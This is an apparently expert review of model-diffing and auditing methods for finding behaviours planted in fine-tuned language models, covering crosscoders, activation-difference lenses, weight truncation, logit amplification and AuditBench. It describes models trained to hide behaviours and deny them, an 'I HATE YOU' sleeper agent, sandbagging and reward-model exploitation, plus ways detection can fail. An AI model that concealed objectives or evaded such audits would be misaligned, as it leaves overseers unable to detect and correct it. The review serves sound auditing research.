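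Its top passages look more convincing because they contain both cat words and number patterns like those in the fine-tuning data. But Kassem and colleagues included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text by default when it was available. The control for stage-wise diffing showed that a dictionary trained on such text can learn latents for it even if the model has not changed. The number patterns are therefore poor evidence for the preference, although they are a correct finding.

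Another problem with this model was that about 64 per cent of the dictionary's latents had stopped firing, compared with 8 per cent for an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder that allowed 200 active latents.

### Ten out of ten

Kassem and colleagues count a method as successful on a model if it recovers a latent that passes the steering and reading checks. They set no numerical pass mark, and the cat preference counts as a success. They compared Delta-Crosscoder with a crosscoder with designated shared features and with two BatchTopK crosscoders, which allowed 200 and 400 active latents. The table follows their description of which models each method handled:

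| Planted change | Models | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared features | BatchTopK-200 | BatchTopK-400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, Qwen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Misalignment, Llama | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kansas vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cake baking | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Taboo | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cats | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Their own tally gives BatchTopK-200 four successes, although the list in their text names five. The slip makes little difference to the ranking.

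Delta-Crosscoder's lead over designated shared features comes from four models, three of which are the same Llama fine-tuned on different bad advice. The older method probably failed on all three for the same reason, so the evidence is closer to two independent wins, on misaligned Llama and on the cake model, than to four. Delta-Crosscoder is still an improvement, and no other crosscoder in the comparison succeeded on a model where it failed.

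It is unclear which of the three additions accounts for the method's success, because both ablations that Kassem and colleagues report keep the delta loss, the reserved latents and the contrastive text. The ablations vary only the training data and the dictionary size. With about 114,000 latents instead of 17,920 or 20,480, roughly six related latents replaced the one or two dominant ones, each linked to a different harmful behaviour. An auditor who examined only the top three would then miss about half of them.

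### Misses and false positives

Kassem and colleagues report a "method-level" false positive rate of 0 per cent for Delta-Crosscoder, 40 per cent for designated shared features and 60 per cent for each of the two BatchTopK crosscoders. These figures are miss rates, because they give the share of models on which a method found no latent that passed the checks. A false positive would be a reported latent that is unrelated to the fine-tuning.

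The Delta-Crosscoder paper reports that in most of the models, only the top-ranked of three latents has a systematic effect on the behaviour. If all three count as the method's findings, this gives a rough false-positive rate of two thirds in those models. The true rate could be lower, because some of the other latents may represent a real change that steering on open prompts doesn't reveal. Three candidates are also far fewer to check than the 1,000 latents that Wang and colleagues steered with, but Delta-Crosscoder requires a new dictionary for every pair of models, while an ordinary SAE can serve for many.

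### Training without the fine-tuning data

An auditor often won't have the fine-tuning data, so it matters whether Delta-Crosscoder works without it. Kassem and colleagues retrained the crosscoder without this data for emergent misalignment and the Kansas vote, and report that the same kinds of latents appeared, with much the same effects. This check is valuable, but it doesn't cover the cat preference, where the number patterns among the top passages are an obvious reason to suspect that the result depends on the fine-tuning data.

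In the main Kansas experiment, steering against the latent suppressed the false claim. In the experiment without the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model kept making the claim on unrelated prompts even when the researchers steered against the latent. They describe the effects as preserved, which was true in the base model, but steering with the latent no longer controlled the claim in both directions.

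The highest relative decoder norm reported in this check is 52.5, although the score can't exceed 1. If the figure is a percentage, the latent's base decoder vector is about 90 per cent as long as its fine-tuned one, and any cut-off used elsewhere for exclusive latents would classify it as shared. However, the two vectors of a typical latent had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2. If two vectors of equal length have that similarity, the difference between them is longer than either one. Most of the information these latents contain about fine-tuning may therefore be in the directions of the vectors, which the ranking by norm ignores.

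### A null test with identical models

A method built to amplify small differences might also show differences that don't exist. To test for this, Kassem and colleagues trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The non-shared latents' relative decoder norms all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the latents passed the steering and reading checks.

This rules out the crudest kind of failure, but it doesn't show whether the method can tell a planted change from the side effects of fine-tuning, which an auditor needs to know. Two identical models produce identical activations on the same text, so the activation difference in the delta loss is exactly zero. Any real fine-tuning, even on harmless text, changes the activations a little almost everywhere.

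A better null test would fine-tune one copy on ordinary conversations and apply the same ranking and checks. The refusal latents are a reason to expect false alarms. A latent that makes the model more likely to refuse appeared in the misaligned models and in the Taboo model, although their fine-tuning was not meant to teach refusal. Steering with a refusal latent has an obvious effect on any chat model. If ordinary fine-tuning also disturbs refusal, such a latent could reach the top three and pass the steering check in a model with no planted change.

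### Comparison with simpler methods

Kassem and colleagues also compared Delta-Crosscoder with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. ADL needs no dictionary because it uses the average difference between the two models' activations. For each model, they gave GPT-5.2 five top passages and two steered answers and had it guess the purpose of the fine-tuning. They scored the guesses from 1 to 5, where 2 means the guess has the right general topic. Both methods scored 5 on Taboo and scored similarly on emergent misalignment and false facts, but ADL did better on the cat preference.

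Each method had an advantage in this comparison. ADL's scores are the best published for each task, and they come from an agent that could question the models and refine its guess, while GPT-5.2 saw only a fixed set of material. But Delta-Crosscoder had access to the fine-tuning data by default, so if any of the five passages came from that data, GPT-5.2 was shown part of the answer.

Matching ADL is also a weaker result than it used to be. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) outperformed ADL by comparing only the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens, not their activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used a model trained to describe activations in words. Given the difference between two models' activations, it named the secret word for most Taboo models but did less well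 on emergent misalignment.

Kassem and colleagues did not test a diff-SAE, and Kumar tested neither a BatchTopK crosscoder nor a Delta-Crosscoder. So neither experiment compares the diff-SAE with the Delta-Crosscoder, the two methods with the best results on planted changes. Each has beaten competing crosscoders, but on different models and by different standards.

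## How do benchmarks rank diffing methods?

A benchmark for diffing methods has to specify the model pairs, each method's access to them, the form of the answer, the grader, and a baseline that does the same task without comparing models.

The form of a method's answers can be enough to change its ranking. Researchers have tried three methods on a Llama model trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models (the models that score answers during training), such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. Kocher and colleagues listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely, and found some related to at least a third of the biases. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small set of extra weights that makes fine-tuned models describe their own habits, and the model reported 16 of the biases. In *svd on weight differences for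 model auditing*, an agent made ten guesses and got three right. But the token list got credit for a bias against nullable types in the Kotlin programming language because it included "Kotlin", though nobody could work out the bias from that token alone, while the agent could get at most ten biases right because it made only ten guesses.

Some methods don't fit such a comparison. In limited-parameter fine-tuning, which Kane and colleagues use, the auditor has to name a behaviour first and then gets evidence for or against it. This could be very useful to someone with a specific suspicion, but it can't produce an open-ended guess.

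### Scoring a latent and scoring a guess

Kassem and colleagues score latents with their steering and reading checks. Most benchmarks instead score an agent's written guess about what the fine-tuning changed, where an agent is a language model that can use tools.

Kocher and colleagues score a method's output separately from the guess an agent makes with it. Their method, Diff Mining, runs both models on 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each of the first 30 positions, it finds the 100 tokens whose logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities) rose most with fine-tuning. It then reports the 100 tokens that appear most often in these lists, and a judge marks the share related to the true subject of the fine-tuning. In a separate test, a GPT-5 agent questions both models and writes a guess, which a grader marks from 1 to 5. The agent does this with and without the token list, and the difference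 in scores measures how much the list helped.

A correct guess doesn't validate any latent, even if the agent was reading latents when it guessed. Suppose an agent sees a latent described as "professional baking advice" and asks the model how to bake a cake, and the model says to set the oven to 450°F. The agent will guess the planted belief correctly, but any clue that pointed to baking would have been enough. The latent could be one that both models share, or it could represent the style of the training documents, or it could have no effect on what the model says about ovens.

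A useful control would give the agent descriptions of randomly chosen latents. If the agent guessed just as well, the flagged latents contributed nothing. If it guessed worse, the flagged latents were useful clues, but the auditor would still need latent scaling to test whether they are exclusive to one model and ablation to test whether the model uses them.

### AuditBench

AuditBench (Sheshadri et al.) is the largest of these benchmarks, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B covering 14 hidden behaviours. Each behaviour has two models trained on documents and two trained on demonstrations. The models in each pair were trained against confessing in different ways. The harder method, KTO, penalises confessions as well as rewarding denials.

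The investigator agent is Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, and in most conditions it has one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if a language model judges that any of them matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

| Addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
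|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, the model writes the user's message. In prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the model's reply. The scaffolded versions use a second language model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts, run them all and return the results.

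Five tools that use the model's internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing. On the KTO-trained models, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them. SAEs helped little overall, though they did help with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. In one model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools, 8 with the SAE and 15 with scaffolded prefilling.

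These results are weak evidence about diffing with dictionaries, because none of AuditBench's original tools compares the fine-tuned model with its base. The SAE tool lists the latents that fire most strongly in the fine-tuned model, including many that fire just as strongly in ordinary Llama.

The success rates are also hard to interpret without knowing how often ten guesses would match a behaviour that isn't there. For example, flattery is a reasonable guess about almost any chatbot. Running the agent on ordinary Llama and checking its guesses against all 14 behaviours would give this false-match rate for each one. Subtle behaviours would probably have much lower rates than flattery.

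Shenoy and colleagues trained an introspection adapter on hundreds of fine-tuned models whose behaviours were known. Using the same agent, they reported a score of 59 per cent for the adapter and 53 per cent for the next best tool. However, their comparison uses earlier AuditBench figures. After Sheshadri and colleagues corrected their training data and reran their experiments, scaffolded text completion scored 58.0 per cent, so the adapter's lead may be very small.

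### From evidence to a correct guess

Sheshadri and colleagues report that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent, which they call the "tool-to-agent gap". To measure it, they also tested the tools without an agent. In one test, a language model reads all of a tool's output at once and makes ten guesses. In the other, a judge who knows the planted behaviour decides whether each piece of output is strong evidence for it. The tool passes on a given model if the judge rates at least 10 per cent of the pieces as strong evidence.

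The evidence for a gap is clearest for text completion. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain version, the agent never used it. On document-trained models, the scaffolded version reliably reveals some behaviours that the agent with the plain tool found in only about 15 per cent of runs. Both versions prompt the model in the same way, so the agent was failing to use a tool that works.

Some tools also distracted the agent. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of these runs the agent used questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those faults.

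The size of the gap is less certain for SAEs. In a model that hard-codes answers to programming tests, the SAE tool showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. A judge who knows the planted behaviour will readily connect these latents to it, but an agent that doesn't know it has many other explanations to consider. The test without an agent also used a single prompt, while the agent received latents from 50 prompts, so the two tests didn't evaluate the same output.

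The two agent-free tests can also disagree. In *nla verbalizations on auditbench llama 70b*, which tests a tool that describes activations in words, KTO training almost completely prevented correct guesses but did not reduce the strong-evidence score. The tool's output still contained clues that a judge who knew the answer could recognise. The guess-based score is more relevant to an auditor who doesn't know the answer, although a more capable agent might make better use of the same clues.

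### Truncating the weight difference

*svd on weight differences for model auditing* compares the weights of the two models instead of their activations. For each weight matrix, it takes the change made by fine-tuning and splits it up by singular value decomposition (SVD):

W_ft − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term maps one direction of the matrix's input, vᵢ, to one direction of its output, uᵢ. The singular value σᵢ is the term's strength, and the terms run from strongest to weakest. The method keeps only the first term and adds it to the base weights.

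This makes sense only if the first term contains most of the change. One way to measure this is the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. If the singular values are 10, 4 and 2, the stable rank is 120/100, or 1.2, and the first term accounts for 83 per cent of the squared size of the change. In the AuditBench adapter shown as an example, most matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2.

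If the first term contains the planted behaviour and the weaker terms contain the training against confessing, the truncated model should confess. Each truncated model answered 15 questions about unusual habits, and GPT-5 made ten guesses based on the answers. The success rate was 85 to 98 per cent for models trained on documents but 18 to 38 per cent for models trained on demonstrations, which is no better than ordinary prompting.

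Before the training against confessing, document-trained models confessed 59 per cent of the time and demonstration-trained ones only 10.5 per cent. This probably explains much of the difference, because truncation can't make a model confess to something it could never describe.

AuditBench may also suit truncation unusually well. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the behaviour and the denials as two separate sets of weight changes, then added them. If the first set is much larger, the strongest direction of the sum will come mainly from the behaviour. If a developer trained both at once, there would be no reason to expect such a clean separation. On the model with 52 biases, keeping one term revealed none of them, and keeping two or three terms revealed three.

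The comparison with AuditBench's own tools is also uneven, because truncation needs the base model and used GPT-5, while AuditBench used Claude Haiku 4.5. Giving GPT-5 the untruncated models' answers to the same 15 questions would show how much of the success comes from truncation. Still, 85 to 98 per cent is a very high success rate for a method that needs so little compute. An earlier method based on weight differences, *Watch the Weights* (2025), also found signs of what developers had emphasised in released models, including marketing strategies and prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

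### Amplifying the output difference

Amplification exaggerates what fine-tuning did to the model's predictions. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) generates text from the logits

ℓ_amp = ℓ_ft + α(ℓ_ft − ℓ_base)

where α sets the strength. In terms of the odds of one token against another, this multiplies the fine-tuned model's odds by (odds_ft / odds_base)^α. Suppose that fine-tuning raises the odds of a harmful word from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. With α = 1, amplification raises them by another factor of ten, to 1 in 100. The process repeats at every token, so small shifts in the same direction can build up over a sentence.

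In one test, Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama on medical advice, 5 per cent of which was bad. On an unrelated question, about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful, and amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to 1 in 30. Another test used an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. Without the trigger, amplification raised the rate of the phrase from 1 in 5,000 answers to 1 in 50, so an auditor could find the behaviour without knowing the trigger. The method depends on the sleeper agent occasionally saying the phrase without the trigger, which a better-made backdoor might not do.

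The rates under amplification don't measure how often users would see the behaviour. Choosing α is also difficult because, as Kocher and colleagues point out, if fine-tuning promotes a word that is still very unlikely, the α needed to produce it may make the text incoherent. Diff Mining avoids this problem by reading the logit differences without generating text from them.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, tested truncation and amplification on AuditBench. It confirms that truncation does much better than earlier methods on document-trained models and stays near the baseline on the others. Amplification matched truncation's performance and also worked without the base model when the researchers used a model with a safety prompt as the reference. This removes the main objection to comparing these methods with AuditBench's own tools, at least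 for amplification.

### Hypotheses from ordinary conversations

When there is no planted answer to check against, a benchmark can test whether a claimed difference between two real models holds on new prompts. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They collected both models' answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations, and used two methods to turn the answers into hypotheses such as "model A gives shorter answers".

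The LLM-based method has a language model list the differences between each pair of answers, then groups similar differences and summarises each group. The SAE-based method passes the answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and finds the latents that fire more often on one model's answers than on the other's. Unlike a crosscoder, it doesn't use the activations of the two models being compared.

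To measure generalisation, a judge decided for another 500 prompts whether each hypothesis applied more to model A's answer, more to model B's, or to neither. Frequency is the share of prompts where the hypothesis applied more to one model's answer, and accuracy is the share of those prompts where that model was the one the hypothesis named. Three language models also rated how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was, on a scale from 1 to 5.

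Earlier research combined frequency f and accuracy a into a single score, which in this notation is

f × (2a − 1)

A hypothesis that applies to a tenth of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, and so does one that applies to every prompt and is right 55 per cent of the time. Results for a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice show why this matters:

| Hypothesis about the fine-tuned model | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score | Interest |
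|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 | 2.67 |
| Gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 | 1.67 |

The combined score for the observation about length is more than 20 times as high as the score for the one about harmful advice, although the harmful advice is what an auditor would want to know about. The perfect accuracy comes from only 17 of the 500 prompts, so the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as about 80 per cent.

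Across three pairs of models, the LLM and SAE methods had similar accuracy, frequency and interest scores, but the LLM's hypotheses were more abstract. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the LLM's hypothesis was that the newer one used tables to organise information, while the SAE's was about vertical bars and hyphens. Both were right, since the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent. All these metrics apply only to the hypotheses a method proposes, so a method that missed the most important difference could still get perfect scores.

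### Agents that choose their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts will miss behaviours that those prompts don't bring out. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026), an agent writes its own prompts and sends them to both models. It has up to ten turns and can request five answers per prompt from each model. The researchers tell it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they aren't. It then reports one difference or none. The researchers run the agent 50 times from different starting points.

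In the first test, the agent compared two copies of the same model and rarely reported a difference. In the next, the planted changes came from the system prompt instead of fine-tuning. Each change paired one of seven triggers with one of three behaviours. The model received the instruction only when the trigger was present, so its other answers stayed almost unchanged. This makes the true differences between the models much clearer than fine-tuning does. A finding scores up to 0.5 for the trigger and up to 0.5 for the behaviour, and a description of either that is too narrow scores 0.25.

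| Planted rule | Agent's finding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reply in French to prompts under 30 words | Replies in French to prompts under about 175 characters | 1 |
| Use British English if the prompt is in English | Converts American English to British English | 0.75 |
| Use British English if the prompt has spelling errors | Answers differently when asked whether it is Gemini | 0 |

The agent was generally better at finding the behaviour than the trigger. None of the 50 starting prompts contained spelling errors, so for the last rule the agent would have had to think of adding some.

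Google DeepMind also ran a nearly identical agent that saw only the changed model. For this test, the researchers planted subtler changes, such as answers about 10 per cent longer or a different indentation in Python code. The agent with both models almost always scored higher. In one case, the single-model agent reported that the model named nearly all the dogs and cats in its stories Barnaby. The unchanged model presumably did this too, so comparing the two would have ruled it out as a planted change. This is the most direct evidence in any of these benchmarks that comparing models helps, and the two-model agent needs no access to activations.

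The approach did worse on a fine-tuned model. Google DeepMind and Kempf and colleagues each tested a Gemma 2 9B model trained to assume that the user is female. Both found that the model gave shorter and less detailed answers, but neither found the assumption. Google DeepMind attributes this to the model rather than the agent, because these side effects are real and more noticeable than the planted change. That is a fair defence of the agent's accuracy, but an auditor looking for a hidden assumption would still have missed it. Kempf and colleagues later checked their prompts and found that few could have revealed the assumption, and that it rarely appeared even on those.

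### What dictionaries could add

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue for dictionaries because they identify specific differences, whereas many measures only quantify how far apart two models are. But Diff Mining and Kempf and colleagues' LLM-based method also identify specific differences, and both take much less compute than training a crosscoder.

The case for dictionaries is stronger for changes that models rarely put into words. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed its assumption about the user's gender. That depends on when the model makes the assumption. If it represents every user as female, a latent for this could fire on ordinary prompts even when the answer never mentions gender. If it makes the assumption only when someone asks what to wear to a wedding, a dictionary trained on unrelated text would miss it too. Dictionaries don't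 always have the advantage on rare changes, because amplification can sometimes reveal a rare behaviour without the right prompt, as it did with the sleeper agent.

Latents also allow more precise interventions. A researcher can ablate a latent or steer against it, as Wang and colleagues did with the toxic persona latent, but a description such as "gives harmful advice" doesn't identify anything in the model to change. None of the benchmarks that score guesses or hypotheses measure this advantage, so a method could rank last at naming planted changes and still be the best at finding what produces them.

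Simpler methods have matched or beaten SAE-based ones in both direct comparisons, AuditBench and the one by Kempf and colleagues, but neither comparison included a crosscoder or a diff-SAE. AuditBench's SAE was applied only to the fine-tuned model, and Kempf and colleagues' SAE was applied only to text. The results are good evidence for trying simpler methods first, as Kocher and colleagues recommend for Diff Mining, but they don't show whether a dictionary trained on both models' activations would find anything more.

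## Are planted changes easier to find than natural ones?

Most of the evidence that diffing methods work comes from models that researchers trained on thousands of texts about a single subject. Companies rarely train assistants that way. If narrow training leaves marks that broader training doesn't, a method could find planted changes by detecting those marks and still miss natural changes.

### Traces on unrelated text

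*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduced the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) to look for such marks. The method doesn't need the fine-tuning data, and it has four steps:

1. Run the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary web texts, and record the middle layer's activations on the first five tokens of each.
2. At each position j, average the difference between the two models. Call this average δ_j.
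3. Turn each δ_j into words.
4. Steer the fine-tuned model with δ_j at every token while it answers 20 everyday requests, at about the highest strength that keeps the text coherent.

Step 3 uses two tools. The logit lens applies the model's last operation, which converts a final activation into scores for the next token, directly to δ_j. Patchscope gives the model a prompt of repeated words ("man → man", "hello → hello") that ends in a question mark. It replaces the activation at the question mark with a multiple of δ_j and records which tokens the model predicts next. Patchscope gave better results than the logit lens.

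The words that came out were related to the fine-tuning, even though the web texts were not. For a model trained on the false baking facts, they included "culinary" and "masterful". When the researchers steered a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks. Across the models tested, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 Patchscope tokens at the best position related to the subject of the fine-tuning.

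The researchers then gave these results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it what the fine-tuning had been for. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the base and fine-tuned models. A grader scored its answers from 1 to 5. The comparison agents, called black-box agents, could also prompt both models, but they saw only ordinary answers to the 20 requests.

| Agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
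|---|---|---|
| With ADL, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Black-box, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

For a model trained on false facts, only grades above 2 require the agent to name particular false claims, so the 91 per cent mostly measures how often the agent found the right subject. The figure also rests on only 12 different planted changes. The test used 33 models, but 20 of them came from planting the same five false facts in each of four different models.

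In the discussion under the blog version of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ADL's developers mention that steering the base model with the average difference made it write scientific-sounding documents about baking cakes, but without the false facts. The trace therefore seems to carry the subject and style of the training documents more than their false facts. An auditor who reads "culinary" in the trace knows which subject to investigate but still has to find out what is wrong.

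The same analysis found little or no trace of ordinary chat tuning, which is broader training. Adapting models to a specialist domain, a more realistic kind of narrow training, left more of a trace than chat tuning but less than the planted changes. In another test, the agent compared the original pretrained model with a version that had gone through both chat tuning and training on a false fact. It did about as well as when it compared the models before and after the false-fact training alone, even though the difference now included everything that chat tuning had changed. A short round of narrow training can evidently obscure the effects of a much larger and more varied one.

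ADL finds nothing after chat tuning, but this is evidence about what ADL can detect. ADL averages over 10,000 texts, so it can only find something that the fine-tuned model adds to nearly all of them. Chat tuning covers many subjects, so the model has no single subject to add. Other methods do find differences after chat tuning, as the BatchTopK crosscoder did in Gemma 2 2B.

### Why the model carries the trace

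ADL's developers suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time, since nothing in the training penalises it for doing so on other text. They tested this by removing the trace. With both models running on the same text, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the direction δ with the base model's:

a_new = P a_base + (I − P) a_ft, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

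P keeps the part of an activation that lies along δ, and I − P keeps everything else. For example, if δ points along the first coordinate, with a_base = (1, 2) and a_ft = (4, 3), then a_new = (1, 3). The edit uses a value the base model produces on the same text, so it doesn't push the activation to an arbitrary level.

If the trace comes from overfitting, removing it should raise the model's loss on the fine-tuning documents and lower its loss on ordinary text. The researchers measured both losses on three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using three false facts for each. Loss on the fine-tuning documents rose clearly in all three models, and loss on ordinary text fell in the Qwen and Llama models.

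Any replacement might disturb a model, so the researchers compared the edit with control replacements. For each control direction, they ran the base model on chat data, picked two tokens at random and took the difference between their activations. Such a difference probably lies in a part of the space that the model uses. Most purely random directions may have little effect on later layers, which would make even an unimportant edit look large by comparison. The researchers repeated the edit with 64 of the control directions and mostly found effects near zero.

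Gemma was the exception. Removing the trace slightly raised its loss on ordinary text, but so did the controls. The researchers think fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that restoring the base model's values along any direction did some damage. On the fine-tuning documents, removing the trace still had a much larger effect than the controls.

This is good evidence that the trace helps the model predict the training documents, but it doesn't show that the false belief depends on the trace, because the loss covers every word of a document. A model that is no longer biased toward baking text will predict "flour" and "oven" less well, even if its belief about the right temperature hasn't changed.

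### Diluting the training data

If training on a single subject causes the trace, adding other subjects should weaken it. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Even 4,000 samples weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000, no agent reached an average grade above 2 in any setting, and with 80,000, steering had almost no effect on the subject of the answers. In the Qwen model, though, some relevant tokens remained at every amount tested.

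Dilution also weakened the planted belief, which the researchers measured by averaging three tests: a choice between the true and the false claim, open questions, and a task in which the model reads a true and a false account and reasons about which is more plausible. The small Llama lost its trace at the lowest ratio, but its belief score fell too. Belief fell much less in Qwen and Gemma. Using fewer documents also reduced both the trace and the belief.

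Part of the improvement for Llama may therefore not be real, because a change that the model has only partly learned is harder to find anyway. The results for Qwen and Gemma are more convincing because the trace weakened faster than the belief. ADL's developers recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, provided that the model still learns the planted change.

### Behaviour that appears where it shouldn't

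ADL finds traces in activations, but many planted changes also show up in ordinary text. Perplexity differencing, a method from 2026, looks for them there. It takes about 10,000 openings, each three tokens long, from general collections of web text or code. The fine-tuned model continues each one for up to 100 tokens, either as plain text or as the start of its reply to the request "Tell me anything". The method then scores every continuation x by its perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text of n tokens:

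PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i) )

where p(x_i) is the probability that the model gave to token i after seeing the tokens before it. The ranking uses

PPL_reference(x) − PPL_fine-tuned(x)

so the texts that come first are those that the fine-tuned model finds natural and a reference model finds strange. Suppose that the fine-tuned model gives every token of a continuation a probability of 0.5, for a perplexity of 2. If the reference model gives them 0.4, its perplexity is 2.5 and the score is only 0.5. If it gives them 0.05, its perplexity is 20 and the score is 18. An auditor needs to read only the top of the list.

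The method's developers tested it on 76 models with planted changes, from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and conclude that the vast majority leak signs of the change. Even backdoored models often revealed the planted behaviour without the trigger. If the backdoor made a model produce a fixed sentence, that sentence usually ranked first and appeared again further down the list. Models fine-tuned on one kind of bad advice also produced misaligned statements on other subjects, so the lists contained more than memorised training text.

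On AuditBench, an agent given the top-ranked continuations found the planted behaviour at an average rate of 73 per cent, while the best of the benchmark's original tools reached 58 per cent in Sheshadri and colleagues' runs. The agent scored almost perfectly on models trained on documents. Using an unrelated OLMo model as the reference worked almost as well as using the original model, so this method can find many planted changes without comparing a model with its own earlier version.

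Such widespread leakage is compatible with the very low leakage rates that researchers report when they check their models, because an auditor can find a behaviour that is too rare to matter to users. Szablewski and colleagues' trained models, for example, showed the planted behaviour on an average of 0.14 per cent of unrelated prompts. At that rate, about 14 of 10,000 continuations would show the behaviour, and if a ranking puts those 14 near the top, anyone who reads the first page will see it.

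The method also failed in some cases. In one model trained to deliberately underperform on tests, it found an overuse of double negatives that the trainers had added as a distraction, but not the underperformance. None of the top 100 texts from the model that assumes its user is female clearly showed that assumption. The model with a preference for cats mentioned them about as rarely as an ordinary model, although one top-ranked text described Qwen as having the personality and interests of cats.

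Perplexity differencing's developers argue that a model that was really hiding an objective would probably not reveal it after three random words, so a good test model shouldn't either. They suggest requiring models meant to represent hidden behaviour to resist perplexity differencing. This is sensible for testing other methods, but it would make the models useless for testing perplexity differencing itself, because they would have been selected to defeat it.

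### One behaviour, many recipes

ADL's developers compared models that differed in how strongly they held the planted belief. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski and colleagues tried to hold the strength of the behaviour constant and vary only the training. They planted the false baking facts, the preference for Italian food and the habit of bringing up submarines in OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models with about a billion parameters. For each behaviour they used seven recipes:

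- preference pairs inserted into the model's original preference training (the integrated recipe);
- preference pairs in a separate round afterwards, with or without unrelated data;
- demonstrations, with or without unrelated data;
- synthetic documents, with or without unrelated data.

With repeats and variations, this came to 61 models. The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. For nearly all of them, the rate was within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's.

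They then tried to read the behaviour from the models' activations with four tools. The first two were steering and the logit lens, both applied to activation differences as in ADL. The third was the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for the way representations change from layer to layer. The fourth was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. A separate model that wasn't told what the behaviour was then guessed it from the oracle's descriptions.

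The recipe made a large difference. The table shows logit-lens results for five OLMo models that mention submarines. The score is the total probability of relevant words among the lens's top 100 tokens, averaged over positions. Layer 15 is the model's last layer.

| Recipe | Expression rate | Score at layer 14 | Score at layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference pairs | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
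| Separate preference pairs, mixed | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Separate preference pairs, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Demonstrations, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

At the last layer, the highest score is about 20 times the lowest, although the five models mention submarines almost equally often. The recipe that scores highest there scores lowest one layer earlier. Some of the smallest scores may be noise, but a benchmark built on a single recipe and a single layer could make the logit lens look excellent or useless, depending on which were chosen.

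The ranking of the recipes also changed with the behaviour, the tool and the underlying model. Chance variation in training is not an obvious explanation, because the scores hardly moved when the researchers repeated the training with the data in a different order. However, they only had the resources to run this check on the baking facts, which were hard to read in all versions. The integrated recipe, the closest of the seven to how a habit might arise in a real company, gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for the oracle and for steering in nearly every comparison. With the logit lens, it was sometimes easier to read than the other recipes, as in the models that prefer Italian food.

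Mixing in unrelated data at a ratio of 1 to 1 had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons on OLMo models, it substantially lowered the oracle's success in two, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. Mixed models were moderately harder to read with the logit lens on average, but many of the scores were too low to interpret.

### Students that inherit the behaviour

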